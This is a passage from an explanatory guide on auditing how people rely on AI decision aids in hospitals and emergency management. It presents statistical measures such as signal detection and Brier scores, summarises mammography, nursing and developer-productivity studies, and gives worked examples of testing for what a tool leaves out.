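The reliance loss is the gap between the first two scores, 23 cases. The discrimination loss is the gap between the second and third, 44 cases, and comes from following the tool when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a percentage of what a perfect chooser would gain over the operator or the tool alone, whichever does better. That gain is 62 cases here, so the reliance loss is 37% and the discrimination loss is 71%. They add up to more than 100% because the operators did worse with the tool than the tool did alone.

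The perfect chooser sets too high a standard, because some of the tool's errors may be impossible to recognise from what the operator can see. Guo and colleagues treat the perfect chooser's score as an upper bound. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and working out which source a rational person would follow in each group. An auditor should report both bounds, since the measured losses are smaller against the lower one.

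This separation changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment in which people answered US law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. People needed information about which questions the AI was likely to get wrong, and telling them to be more sceptical would probably not have helped much.

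*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) uses a simple calculation to show how much performance depends on the user's ability to tell good recommendations from bad. In its example, a tool is right 70% of the time and its user 60%. The user accepts half of the tool's recommendations, without being able to tell which are good. After rejecting one, the user has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is worse than either alone. If the user instead accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the tool. The numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the drop to 40%, but such a drop is easy to imagine in an emergency department.

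### A stricter threshold or weaker perception

An operator who misses illness more often in patients the tool has not flagged may have become worse at recognising it, or may recognise it as well as before but want stronger evidence before acting on an unflagged patient. Signal detection theory can distinguish these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each case leaves the operator with an impression of some strength. Patients who are deteriorating tend to produce stronger impressions than stable ones, but the two groups overlap. The operator acts when the impression is stronger than some threshold. Her hit rate H is another name for her sensitivity, and her false-alarm rate F is 1 minus her specificity. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, two formulas recover what the auditor wants to know:

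d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. The first result, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how far apart the two groups appear to the operator, so a higher value means she distinguishes them better. The second, c, is the position of her threshold, and a higher value means she is stricter.

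Suppose an auditor gives both groups of operators the cases that a tool left unflagged. Unaided operators, who don't know what the tool found, have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Aided operators, who can see that the tool raised no flag, have a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided operators | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 |
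| Aided operators | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.00 | −½(0.25 − 1.75) = 0.75 |

The aided operators miss 40% of true cases instead of 20%, but their d′ has hardly changed. If they had kept a d′ of 2.12 and changed only their threshold, their hit rate would have fallen from 80% to 62%. The stricter threshold therefore explains about 18 of the 20 percentage points they lost. These operators can still recognise a deteriorating patient, so retraining them to do so would waste the hospital's money.

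A stricter threshold may even be the right response. If a good tool raises no flag, the patient is less likely to be in danger, and a sensible operator takes that into account. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a formula for how far the threshold should move. It uses the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is how many times more common an impression of exactly that strength is among true cases than among others. Multiplying c by d′ gives the logarithm of this ratio. It is about 1.6 for the unaided operators and 4.5 for the aided ones, so the aided operators demand evidence about 2.8 times as strong. The increase that the tool's silence justifies is

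share of non-cases the tool leaves unflagged ÷ share of true cases the tool leaves unflagged

If the tool leaves 90% of stable patients and 20% of deteriorating patients unflagged, operators are justified in raising their threshold by a factor of 4.5, so those who raised it by a factor of 2.8 relied on the tool too little, if anything. If the tool misses 50% of deteriorating patients, the justified factor is only 1.8, and the same operators are giving too much weight to the absence of a flag. The formula assumes that the unaided threshold was sensible and that the tool and the operator draw on independent information. It will be misleading if they tend to miss the same patients.

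In most of the laboratory studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people moved their threshold less than they should have. The danger of degraded performance comes mainly from weak tools. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator with a d′ of 1 who makes ideal use of a tool with a d′ of 0.5 reaches a d′ of only about 1.08. If she trusts the tool too much, she will do worse than she would alone.

A fall in d′ is more worrying than a change in c, but it doesn't prove that the operator has lost skill. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment which suggested that people discriminate differently depending on whether an alert is present, possibly because they look more carefully when there is one. A nurse who never opens the chart of an unflagged patient will have a low d′ for such patients, however skilled she is. The auditor would have to test her without the tool to find out whether her skill has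 declined. In a small audit, an operator may raise no false alarms, in which case z(F) has no finite value and the auditor has to apply a statistical correction that can noticeably affect the result.

### Confidence

An operator's confidence affects whether she asks a colleague, orders another test or goes on to the next patient. Her confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the decisions she makes with 80% confidence are right.

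Operators' confidence can match their accuracy on average but far exceed it on the cases where the tool is wrong. Suppose the aided operators in the 1,000-case example report 90% confidence in every decision. They are right 89.5% of the time, so their confidence is almost perfectly calibrated overall. On the cases where the tool is wrong, they are right 40% of the time, so their confidence is 50 points too high. If the unaided operators report 80% confidence throughout, they are also well calibrated overall, but their confidence on those same cases is only 18 points too high. On these cases, the tool has made the aided operators wrong more often and less likely to seek help.

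The Brier score is a common measure of how well stated confidence matches outcomes. For each decision, the auditor squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A right decision made with 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The aided operators average 0.05 where the tool is right and 0.49 where it is wrong. The unaided operators average 0.27 where the tool is wrong. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the aided operators' confidence is much less useful than a constant 50% where the tool is wrong.

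The score mixes accuracy with calibration, so an auditor should also report the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also makes sense to ask operators separately how confident they are in the tool and in themselves, because two operators with the same confidence in a decision may need opposite corrections if one trusts the tool too much and the other trusts herself too much. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is about how overrating their own competence can stop people from accepting good advice.

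### Noticing a failure and recovering from it

Accuracy on separate cases is a poor measure of performance when a situation develops over time. AI Frontiers gives the hypothetical example of a weather monitor that misses a sudden downdraught as an airliner comes in to land. By the time the crew notices, the aircraft is losing height and the pilots have twice the work to do in half the time. A safe landing depends on how soon they notice the problem and how quickly they regain control. The article says that experts often struggle with both, but it reports no times for either.

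To measure detection time, an auditor makes the tool fail at a known moment in a simulation and records how long the operator takes to show that she has noticed, for example by checking another instrument or switching the tool off. The auditor has to define that sign in advance. Recovery time runs from that sign until the operator performs as well as an unaided operator would at the same point in the same scenario. Comparing her with her own earlier performance would be unfair because the situation may have become harder since.

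Some operators will never notice a failure, and the auditor must not drop them from the results. Suppose ten nurses each work a 30-minute simulation in which the display stops updating. Six notice, after 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9 minutes. The median for those six is 4 minutes, but the median for all ten is 7.5 minutes if the four who never noticed are counted as taking more than 30 minutes. The auditor should also report that 40% never noticed.

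A nurse who constantly suspects the display will notice a failure quickly but will waste time on false suspicions when the display is working. The auditor therefore needs some simulations in which nothing goes wrong. The test can also usefully continue after the tool has been repaired, because an operator who has just seen the tool fail may reject its good advice for a while, which would appear as a fall in her relative AI reliance.

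### Agreement, speed and self-report

Hospitals and vendors often have figures that are easier to collect, such as the agreement rate, which is the share of decisions that match the tool's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* calls it the agreement fraction. Because it is calculated without a reference standard, it can't show whether operators agree with the tool in the right cases. In the 1,000-case example, the aided operators agree with the tool on 855 cases where it is right and 60 where it is wrong, so their agreement rate is 91.5%. Another group might agree on 875 and 40, which gives the same rate, but it would get 935 cases right instead of 895 and catch 60 of the tool's errors instead of 40. Override logs from live work have the same weakness unless somebody establishes the right answers.

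Speed is also an ambiguous measure. Operators may work faster with a tool because it saves them unnecessary effort or because they have stopped checking its output. Timing them separately on cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong can help distinguish these explanations. If they spend no longer on the cases where it is wrong, they may not be noticing anything unusual about those cases.

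Auditors should also measure how long operators take, because a loss of skill can slow people down before it reduces their accuracy. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people were randomly assigned to work with no AI, cheap AI help or more expensive AI help. In the final phase, when everyone worked alone, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. But people who had had cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had help. In a control room with a deadline, the slower group might well have made more errors.

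Asking operators how much they rely on a tool is the cheapest method, but their answers are unreliable. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

People can be wrong about whether a tool helps or hinders them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers described each task and estimated how long it would take, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had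 cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The programmers recorded the time for each task themselves, so the trial compares two kinds of self-report. A record made after each task is much more trustworthy than an overall impression at the end, and the researchers also had screen recordings. The trial measured time, not the quality of decisions, and involved only 16 people, who used AI tools from early 2025. It is poor evidence of how current tools affect programmers' speed, but much stronger evidence that skilled people can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work, because the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong after weeks of experience.

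METR has since collected more self-reports, which it treats with caution. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, claimed smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers also examined the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could check public work by two of the seven, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

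METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for 47 new participants (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger because of this reluctance to work without AI.

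METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) takes the new data as a sign that recent models materially speed up developers, but calls this kind of trial unreliable. An audit of nurses or radiologists could go wrong in the same way if the people who depend most on a tool decline the unaided test or avoid its hardest cases. The remaining results would then make unaided performance look better than it is. The auditor should choose the cases, record every refusal and unfinished case, and report how the result would change if those operators had done badly.

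## Testing operators with right and wrong advice before deployment

A hospital can find out how its nurses handle a tool's errors before the tool reaches any patients. The auditor gives operators past cases with known outcomes, shows them the tool's advice on some and withholds it on others, and makes sure that the advice is wrong often enough to measure what happens. The test has five steps:

1. Choose cases that range from easy to difficult for an unaided operator.
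2. Within that range, include cases where the tool is strong, mediocre and wrong.
3. Assign operators and cases to aided and unaided conditions at random.
4. Score each kind of case separately.
5. Make the tool fail during a simulated task, and measure whether operators notice and recover.

### Choosing the cases

The auditor first runs the tool on past cases and compares its output with the reference standard to find out where the tool does well and badly. The auditor also needs to know which cases people find difficult, because the tool and its operators may not have the same weaknesses.

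Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, studied mammography software that tended to miss the same cancers as its readers. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that most readers found without help, but only 4 of the 15 that at least half of them missed. AI Frontiers reports the opposite pattern in the nurse experiment by Morey and colleagues, where the algorithm struggled with patients whom nurses judged easily on their own. A tool like that harms performance on routine cases, so a test of only difficult cases would miss the harm. The auditor needs both easy and difficult cases at every level of tool performance.

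The most direct way to measure difficulty is to have a separate group of operators judge the cases unaided. For a first sorting, a small panel's estimates of difficulty may be enough. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues showed six senior readers where the cancer was in each of 30 cases and asked what share of their colleagues would recall the woman for more tests. Their estimates correlated strongly (0.84) with the number of readers who did. The panel's comments also led the researchers to conclude that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. An auditor should identify such cases before the test, since operators could get them right only by luck.

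The wrong advice should come from the tool itself where possible. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues simulated the AI product in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier. A real product's errors might be subtler than simulated ones, or so odd that radiologists would notice them at once. Alberdi and colleagues used real output, but their cases came from a collection that the developer had used to train the software. Software usually does better on its training cases than on new ones, so its errors on them may not be typical. An auditor should use cases that the developer has never had.

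### Joint Activity Testing and the nurse experiment

Morey, Rayo and Woods's laboratory at Ohio State University developed a method called Joint Activity Testing in 2020. It measures how people and a tool perform together on increasingly challenging cases, some of which the tool handles well and some badly. Most of the laboratory's studies had 20 to 30 participants, but the nurse experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, had 462, of whom 450 were nursing students.

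According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant judged ten past intensive-care patients from a display of demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment had four display conditions:

- the patient's data alone
- the data and a prediction, which gave the chance that the patient would need emergency care as a percentage
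- the data and annotations, which highlighted information relevant to the patient's condition
- the data, the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for stable patients, so the result depends on the gap between the two. Suppose participants without the tool give emergency patients an average of 7 and stable patients an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would reduce it to zero. A 120% loss would make it −0.8, so participants would be slightly more concerned about the stable patients, and a nurse who followed those ratings would visit them first.

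The real participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The largest loss was nearly twice the largest gain, though a hospital may rarely see predictions this accurate or this misleading.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the prediction was misleading and the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo told the university that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect the annotations had. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect on performance, so they could mislead people too.

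The bar may have outweighed the annotations because it shows an answer at a glance, while nurses have to work one out from annotations. The experiment did not test that explanation directly. In AI Frontiers, the researchers add that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. They attribute this to a change in how people thought about the patients, rather than to laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the tool. If they are correct, telling nurses to try harder would help little.

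With 462 participants, the researchers could measure average performance on these ten patients precisely. But ten is a small sample of patients, and another ten might have produced a different range of gains and losses. The experiment is also much better evidence about students than about licensed nurses, although the researchers adjusted for differences in clinical experience.

### Assigning operators and cases

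An auditor can have the same operators judge cases with and without the tool, or compare a group that uses the tool with one that doesn't. Using the same operators removes differences in skill between groups, so the auditor needs fewer operators, but they may remember the cases.

In a British trial of the mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues describe, 50 readers judged 180 cases twice, once with the software and once without. The researchers left at least a week between the two readings, a washout period meant to give readers time to forget the cases. They also randomised the order of the two conditions for each reader, so that any remaining memories would help both conditions about equally. A washout period does not remove working habits that operators have picked up from the tool, the carry-over problem that Wang and Baiocchi describe.

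Readers in the trial changed their decisions between the two readings about 28% of the time. Some of these changes must have happened by chance, because experts sometimes judge the same case differently the second time. An auditor can estimate how many by having some operators judge the same cases twice without the tool.

Another design avoids showing any operator the same case twice. The auditor divides the cases into two similar sets, A and B. Half of the operators judge set A with the tool and set B without it, while the other half do the reverse. Every operator therefore works both ways, and every case receives both aided and unaided judgments. If the auditor expects experience with the tool to change how people work without it, it is safer to assign each operator at random to work either with the tool or without it.

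### Scoring each kind of case separately

The British trial found that the software had no significant effect on readers' average sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what happened when the software missed a cancer, but the trial included only about 16 such cases, so they put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked the right place in only 10 of the cancer cases. It had marked only the wrong places in 11 others and nothing in the remaining 9.

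Twenty readers judged the new set with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without the software, and those readers recalled 68%. The table shows the results for each kind of cancer.

| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it | Difference |
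|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Marked only the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |

The loss was largest where the software had marked nothing. All 20 aided readers missed the same two cancers. Of the 19 unaided readers, 6 caught one of them and 4 caught the other. When the researchers excluded the six cancers that were probably invisible, aided readers detected 33% of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers detected 54%.

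Aided readers also raised fewer false alarms (10% compared with 14%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a d′ of 1.33 with the software and 1.55 without. If the aided readers had kept a d′ of 1.55 and only adopted a stricter threshold, they would have recalled about 61% of the women with cancer. The stricter threshold therefore accounts for roughly half of the 16-point loss. This is a rough estimate because averages can hide large differences between readers.

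The researchers planned the unaided group only after seeing the aided results, so they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers. If anything, that difference probably favoured the aided group, but the groups may have differed in other ways too.

A large number of judgments can also give a false impression of precision. The 20 aided readers made 180 judgments on unmarked cancers and got about 38 right. A single cancer accounted for 16 of these. Without it, the share of unmarked cancers that aided readers recalled would have been about 14% instead of 21%. Recruiting another hundred readers would not solve this, because they would judge the same nine cancers. The auditor needs many operators, many cases, and a confidence interval that allows for chance in the selection of both. Statisticians call this a multi-reader,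 multi-case analysis.

Separate scores can also reveal opposite effects on different operators. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the British trial and rated each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect reading. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (interval 3.4 to 25.7). Their scores on the difficult cancers could fall further because they found 40% of them unaided, compared with 29% for the other readers.

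The loss among the best readers is only about 13 decisions by six people. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results, which tends to exaggerate differences. Some of the six may also have ranked highest through luck in the unaided session, and would then probably have done worse in the other session anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because readers' skill ratings were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation only just missed significance, so this argument is weak. An auditor can avoid the problem by ranking operators on a separate set of cases before the test.

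Experienced hospital staff may not catch a tool's errors. Sánchez reports that even the moderately experienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fell from 81.3% of mammograms rated correctly to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. However, the study had only three readers at each level of experience, so it can't show that experience protects people in general.

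### Why operators miss unflagged cases

It would be easy to conclude that readers who missed the unmarked cancers had become complacent. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that omission errors often have other causes, and that they can occur even among readers who distrust the software. They describe three ways in which a tool can lead people to miss more:

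- **Incomplete search.** The mammography software placed an average of about two marks on each case, and many were false. A reader who has to examine and dismiss them has less time and attention for the rest of the image.
- **Using the tool for the wrong purpose.** The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to an area. A reader who has already noticed something suspicious may still treat the absence of a mark as evidence that it is harmless.
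- **A stricter threshold.** A screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If the software prompts readers to recall more women, they may compensate by demanding stronger evidence in unmarked cases.

A stricter threshold can be reasonable if the tool rarely misses a true case, as the signal detection formulas showed. A tool can also cause errors when it is right. For example, a reader may dismiss a correct mark because obviously false ones surround it.

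The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital that blames complacency might require readers to record a provisional decision before seeing the marks. This could make them search more thoroughly, but they might still adopt a stricter threshold, and the extra step would add to their time pressure.

An auditor can look for the cause by recording what operators examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the eye-tracking study described earlier fixated less often, and for less time, when the software had failed to mark a cancer. This suggests that they searched incompletely, but doesn't explain why. A cheaper method is to ask operators to mark everything suspicious before they decide. A reader who marked a cancer and then dismissed it made an error of judgment, while one who never marked it probably didn't notice it.

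### Faulty advice to clinicians

Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which Sánchez suggests may make people more likely to accept it. None of the studies in that review tested this directly, but the randomised trial of 44 physicians described earlier showed that planted errors can worsen diagnostic reasoning.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave a similar test to residents (doctors in specialist training). They assessed breast-imaging cases with a numerical risk estimate and a written interpretation from an AI, which was wrong in one condition. The researchers counted a response as automation bias if the resident chose the same wrong category or next step as the AI.

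This rule is easy to apply, but its results, like a raw commission error rate, must be compared with an unaided rate. A resident may also reject the AI's answer and choose a different wrong one, so an auditor should report separate figures for right answers, errors that match the advice, and other errors.

Testers can also use unaided judgments to check whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. Right advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

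### Correcting for planted errors

In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, the software marked only a third of the cancers correctly. Dratsch and colleagues also planted errors at an unrealistic rate, after first giving ten correct suggestions. A vendor could fairly object that the average results of such tests exaggerate the harm.

Auditors plant errors because they would otherwise see too few. If a tool is wrong on 2% of cases, they would need about 2,500 ordinary cases to find 50 errors. They can avoid the exaggeration by measuring the effect on each kind of case and then weighting it by how common that kind is in real work:

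expected change = sum of (share of real cases × change in performance on that kind of case)

The mammography results show how much difference this makes. An earlier evaluation found that the software marked about 90% of cancers. Suppose that on half of the rest it marks only the wrong places, and on the other half it marks nothing. The expected change in sensitivity is then

0.90 × (−9) + 0.05 × (−13) + 0.05 × (−25) = −10 points

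The loss falls from about 15 points to 10, but about 8 of those 10 points now come from cancers that the software marked correctly. The 9-point difference on those cancers was not statistically significant, and it may reflect chance or a difference between the two groups of readers. If the true difference is zero, the expected loss is 1.9 points. The software might therefore make readers miss about 2 more cancers in every 100, or about 10 more. A test filled with software errors can have too few cases that the software marked correctly to settle the question, so it needs plenty of both.

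The weighting also assumes that operators respond to an error the same way no matter how often errors occur. They may become more suspicious after seeing several, so a test with many planted errors could understate the harm of each one. Readers in the mammography experiment may not have become more suspicious. Only 10 of the 20 aided readers returned a questionnaire, but four of them thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before.

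An auditor can check this assumption by giving a randomly chosen group of operators wrong advice at a realistic rate and comparing how they handle it with how operators in the main test do. Comparing early and late errors within the main test also helps. If operators follow wrong advice less often as the test goes on, their responses to the first few errors are probably a better guide to ordinary work.

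The proportion of true cases also matters. Half of the women in the mammography experiment had cancer, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 do in ordinary screening. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this high proportion is unlikely to explain the difference between their two groups, because both saw the same cases. The lower proportion in a clinic could still make the difference larger or smaller there.

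The instructions can change the result too. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling participants about the costs or benefits of such software had no effect in one experiment, but that a stronger warning reduced over-reliance in the next. A vendor who begins a test with a strong warning may get a better result than the hospital will see later. The auditor should give operators the same training and instructions they will receive at work.

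Even an accurate average is not enough to judge whether the tool is acceptable. Alberdi and colleagues note that a tool may reduce errors on common cases but increase them on rare, difficult ones. The break-even calculation described earlier can account for any greater harm from errors on the rare cases. A tool may also reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group. The auditor should report results for such groups separately if the test includes enough patients from each.

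### Testing recovery from tool failure

To measure detection and recovery times, the auditor needs a simulation in which the situation changes over time, such as a shift with a dozen patients. The tool should work normally long enough for operators to settle into their usual way of using it, then fail without warning while the patients' conditions continue to change.

The auditor should test both obvious and hidden failures. A nurse will notice a blank screen at once, but she may not notice that a normal-looking display has stopped updating, or that it shows low risk for a patient whose heart rate is climbing. The auditor should also vary when the failures occur so that operators cannot warn each other, and have unaided operators work through the same scenario for comparison.

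The auditor can surprise each operator only once, because people who have seen the tool fail will be watching for it. Repeating the test with the same people therefore adds little, and a more precise result requires more operators. If all 20 nurses in a test notice the failure, the true share of nurses who would miss it could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

Developers will naturally want to fix any failure that a test exposes, but AI Frontiers warns that no set of tests finds every weakness and that a fix can introduce new ones. The researchers recommend concentrating on whether people can recognise and recover from failures that nobody anticipated. An auditor who retests a corrected tool should therefore use new cases and new failures, because the developer may have fixed only the problems in the first test.

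## Testing for what the tool leaves out

An auditor can run all the tests described so far and still overlook a fact that the tool ignores. In the nurse experiment by Morey and colleagues, even participants without predictions or annotations judged patients from recorded data, so none of them could have noticed that a patient looked pale. When auditors build their cases from the tool's own records, neither aided nor unaided operators see what those records omit, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the omission harms performance.

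### Model blindness and automation bias

Parmar and colleagues propose the idea of model blindness for tools built on a model of the situation, which are common in emergency management and military command. They name three categories of performance (model-limited, strategy-limited and context-limited) and propose a framework for evaluating model blindness empirically. Their simulations demonstrate its effect on performance, but simulations can show only how a loss would arise under certain assumptions, not how often it happens to real operators.

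An operator affected by model blindness, unlike one with automation bias, may never see the evidence against the tool's output. Suppose two coastal towns expect the same wind, rain and traffic, and a decision tool displays only those facts. A storm surge, sea water that a storm pushes ashore, will flood one town but not the other. The towns look identical on the screen, so even an emergency manager who reads the display carefully will be wrong about one of them if she treats them alike. Telling her to trust the tool less would not help, because she needs the surge forecast, or at least to know that the display omits it.

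Both problems can affect the same decision. A manager may know that surge forecasts exist but not look for one because the display seems complete. To find out which problem matters more, the auditor has to vary what operators can see.

### Listing what the tool discards

The auditor starts by listing all the information an operator would have without the tool, including records, instrument readings, phone calls and direct observation. For each item, the auditor checks whether the tool's model uses it and whether the display shows it. Software can receive a fact and barely use it, so the developer's list of inputs is not enough to show what the model uses. The auditor can test this by changing the fact in stored cases and seeing whether the output changes. Information can also disappear in processing, for example when an hourly average hides a sudden rise.

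The table sorts four facts for an invented evacuation tool. Each combination creates a different risk.

| | The display shows it | The display does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | Wind speed: the operator can check the figure | Road capacity: the operator can't tell if the figure is out of date |
| The model ignores it | Number of care-home residents: the operator may assume that the recommendation allows for them | Storm surge: the operator may not think of it at all |

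The inventory should also include anything on the display that is irrelevant to the decision, such as a count of emergency calls from a distant county. To test whether such an item distracts operators, the auditor can remove it for some of them and leave it for others.

The next step is to ask experts which of the discarded facts can decide a case. The best people to ask did the job before the tool arrived or still work without it. Before seeing the auditor's list, which might steer their answers, they should describe real decisions in which a single fact changed what they did.

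The auditor then builds pairs of cases that look the same on the display but have different right answers because of the discarded fact. People who see only the display will average 50% on such pairs, however skilled they are, because they cannot tell the two cases apart. If they do much better, the test probably contains an unintended clue, such as the name of a town that often floods.

### Forty evacuation decisions

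Suppose an auditor builds 40 cases in which the storm surge makes the tool's recommendation wrong. In half, the wind is moderate and the tool recommends staying, but the surge will flood the town. In the other half, the wind is strong and the tool recommends evacuation, but the sea wall will hold and residents are safer at home. An operator who always evacuates would get half the cases right, and one who always follows the tool would get none right.

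The auditor mixes these with 40 companion cases that have identical displays but a surge that supports the recommendation, because operators might otherwise learn to do the opposite of what the tool advises. The auditor randomly assigns each operator to only one of four conditions, since people who have read a notice about storm surge can't forget it for the next condition. The table shows average results for the 40 cases in which the tool is wrong.

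| What operators see | Right decisions out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, including the surge forecast, without the tool | 30 | 75% |
| The tool's display only | 12 | 30% |
| The tool's display, with the raw data one click away | 18 | 45% |
| The same, with a notice that the tool ignores storm surge | 26 | 65% |

Operators do 45 points worse with the display alone than with the raw data. They know how to use a surge forecast when they have one, so a course on storm surges would not fix most of the loss. If the raw-data group had also scored about 30%, the auditor would have reason to recommend training instead. The raw-data group still gets ten cases wrong. Better training or a clearer forecast might help with those errors, which the tool did not cause.

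Some of the 45 points may come from the tool's wrong recommendation rather than the missing forecast. The auditor can check this by showing another group the same wind, rain and traffic figures without a recommendation. If this group scores 50%, the recommendation accounts for about 20 of the 45 points.

Putting the raw data one click away recovers 15 points, a third of the loss. Most of the harm in this example remains, even though a vendor might argue that the tool hides nothing because operators can always open the full data. The auditor should record which operators open the data. Those who never open it probably don't realise they need it, while those who open it and still decide wrongly may have trouble finding or interpreting the forecast.

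The notice recovers another 20 points without adding any data. These operators had access to the forecast and could use it, but did not know that the tool had left it out. The immediate remedy is to name the missing variable on the display. A general warning that the tool can make mistakes might not work as well, because people still wouldn't know what to check. People may also stop reading a notice that is always there, so the hospital or emergency service should repeat its version of this test after some weeks of use.

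With the notice, operators are still ten points less accurate than with the raw data (65% against 75%). To find out why, the auditor can put the surge forecast on the main display beside the recommendation. If accuracy rises to 75%, operators were missing the forecast because it took an extra click or they hadn't read the notice, and the display should show it permanently. If accuracy stays at 65%, the recommendation is probably still leading people to the wrong answer. The emergency service could then withhold recommendations for coastal storms until the developer adds surge to the model.

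A notice can also do harm if it makes people doubt good advice. Suppose it causes 2 extra errors in every 100 ordinary cases. If s is the share of real cases in which the surge reverses the tool's recommendation, the notice reduces the total number of errors when

35s > 2(1 − s)

This holds when s is more than 2/37, or about 5%. The gain is 35 points because the service would introduce the data link and the notice together. The link raises accuracy from 30% to 45%, and the notice raises it from 45% to 65%. If the service already has the link, the gain is only 20 points and the threshold is about 9%. Both thresholds would be lower if failing to evacuate a town that floods does more damage than the extra errors.

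Adding surge to the model would fix this omission but not the next one, such as a sea wall that collapsed last week. *Believe in the Model* (2011) argues that emergency managers should use model predictions in a more balanced way than they often have. For an auditor, this means repeating the inventory whenever the tool or its surroundings change.

### Experimental evidence

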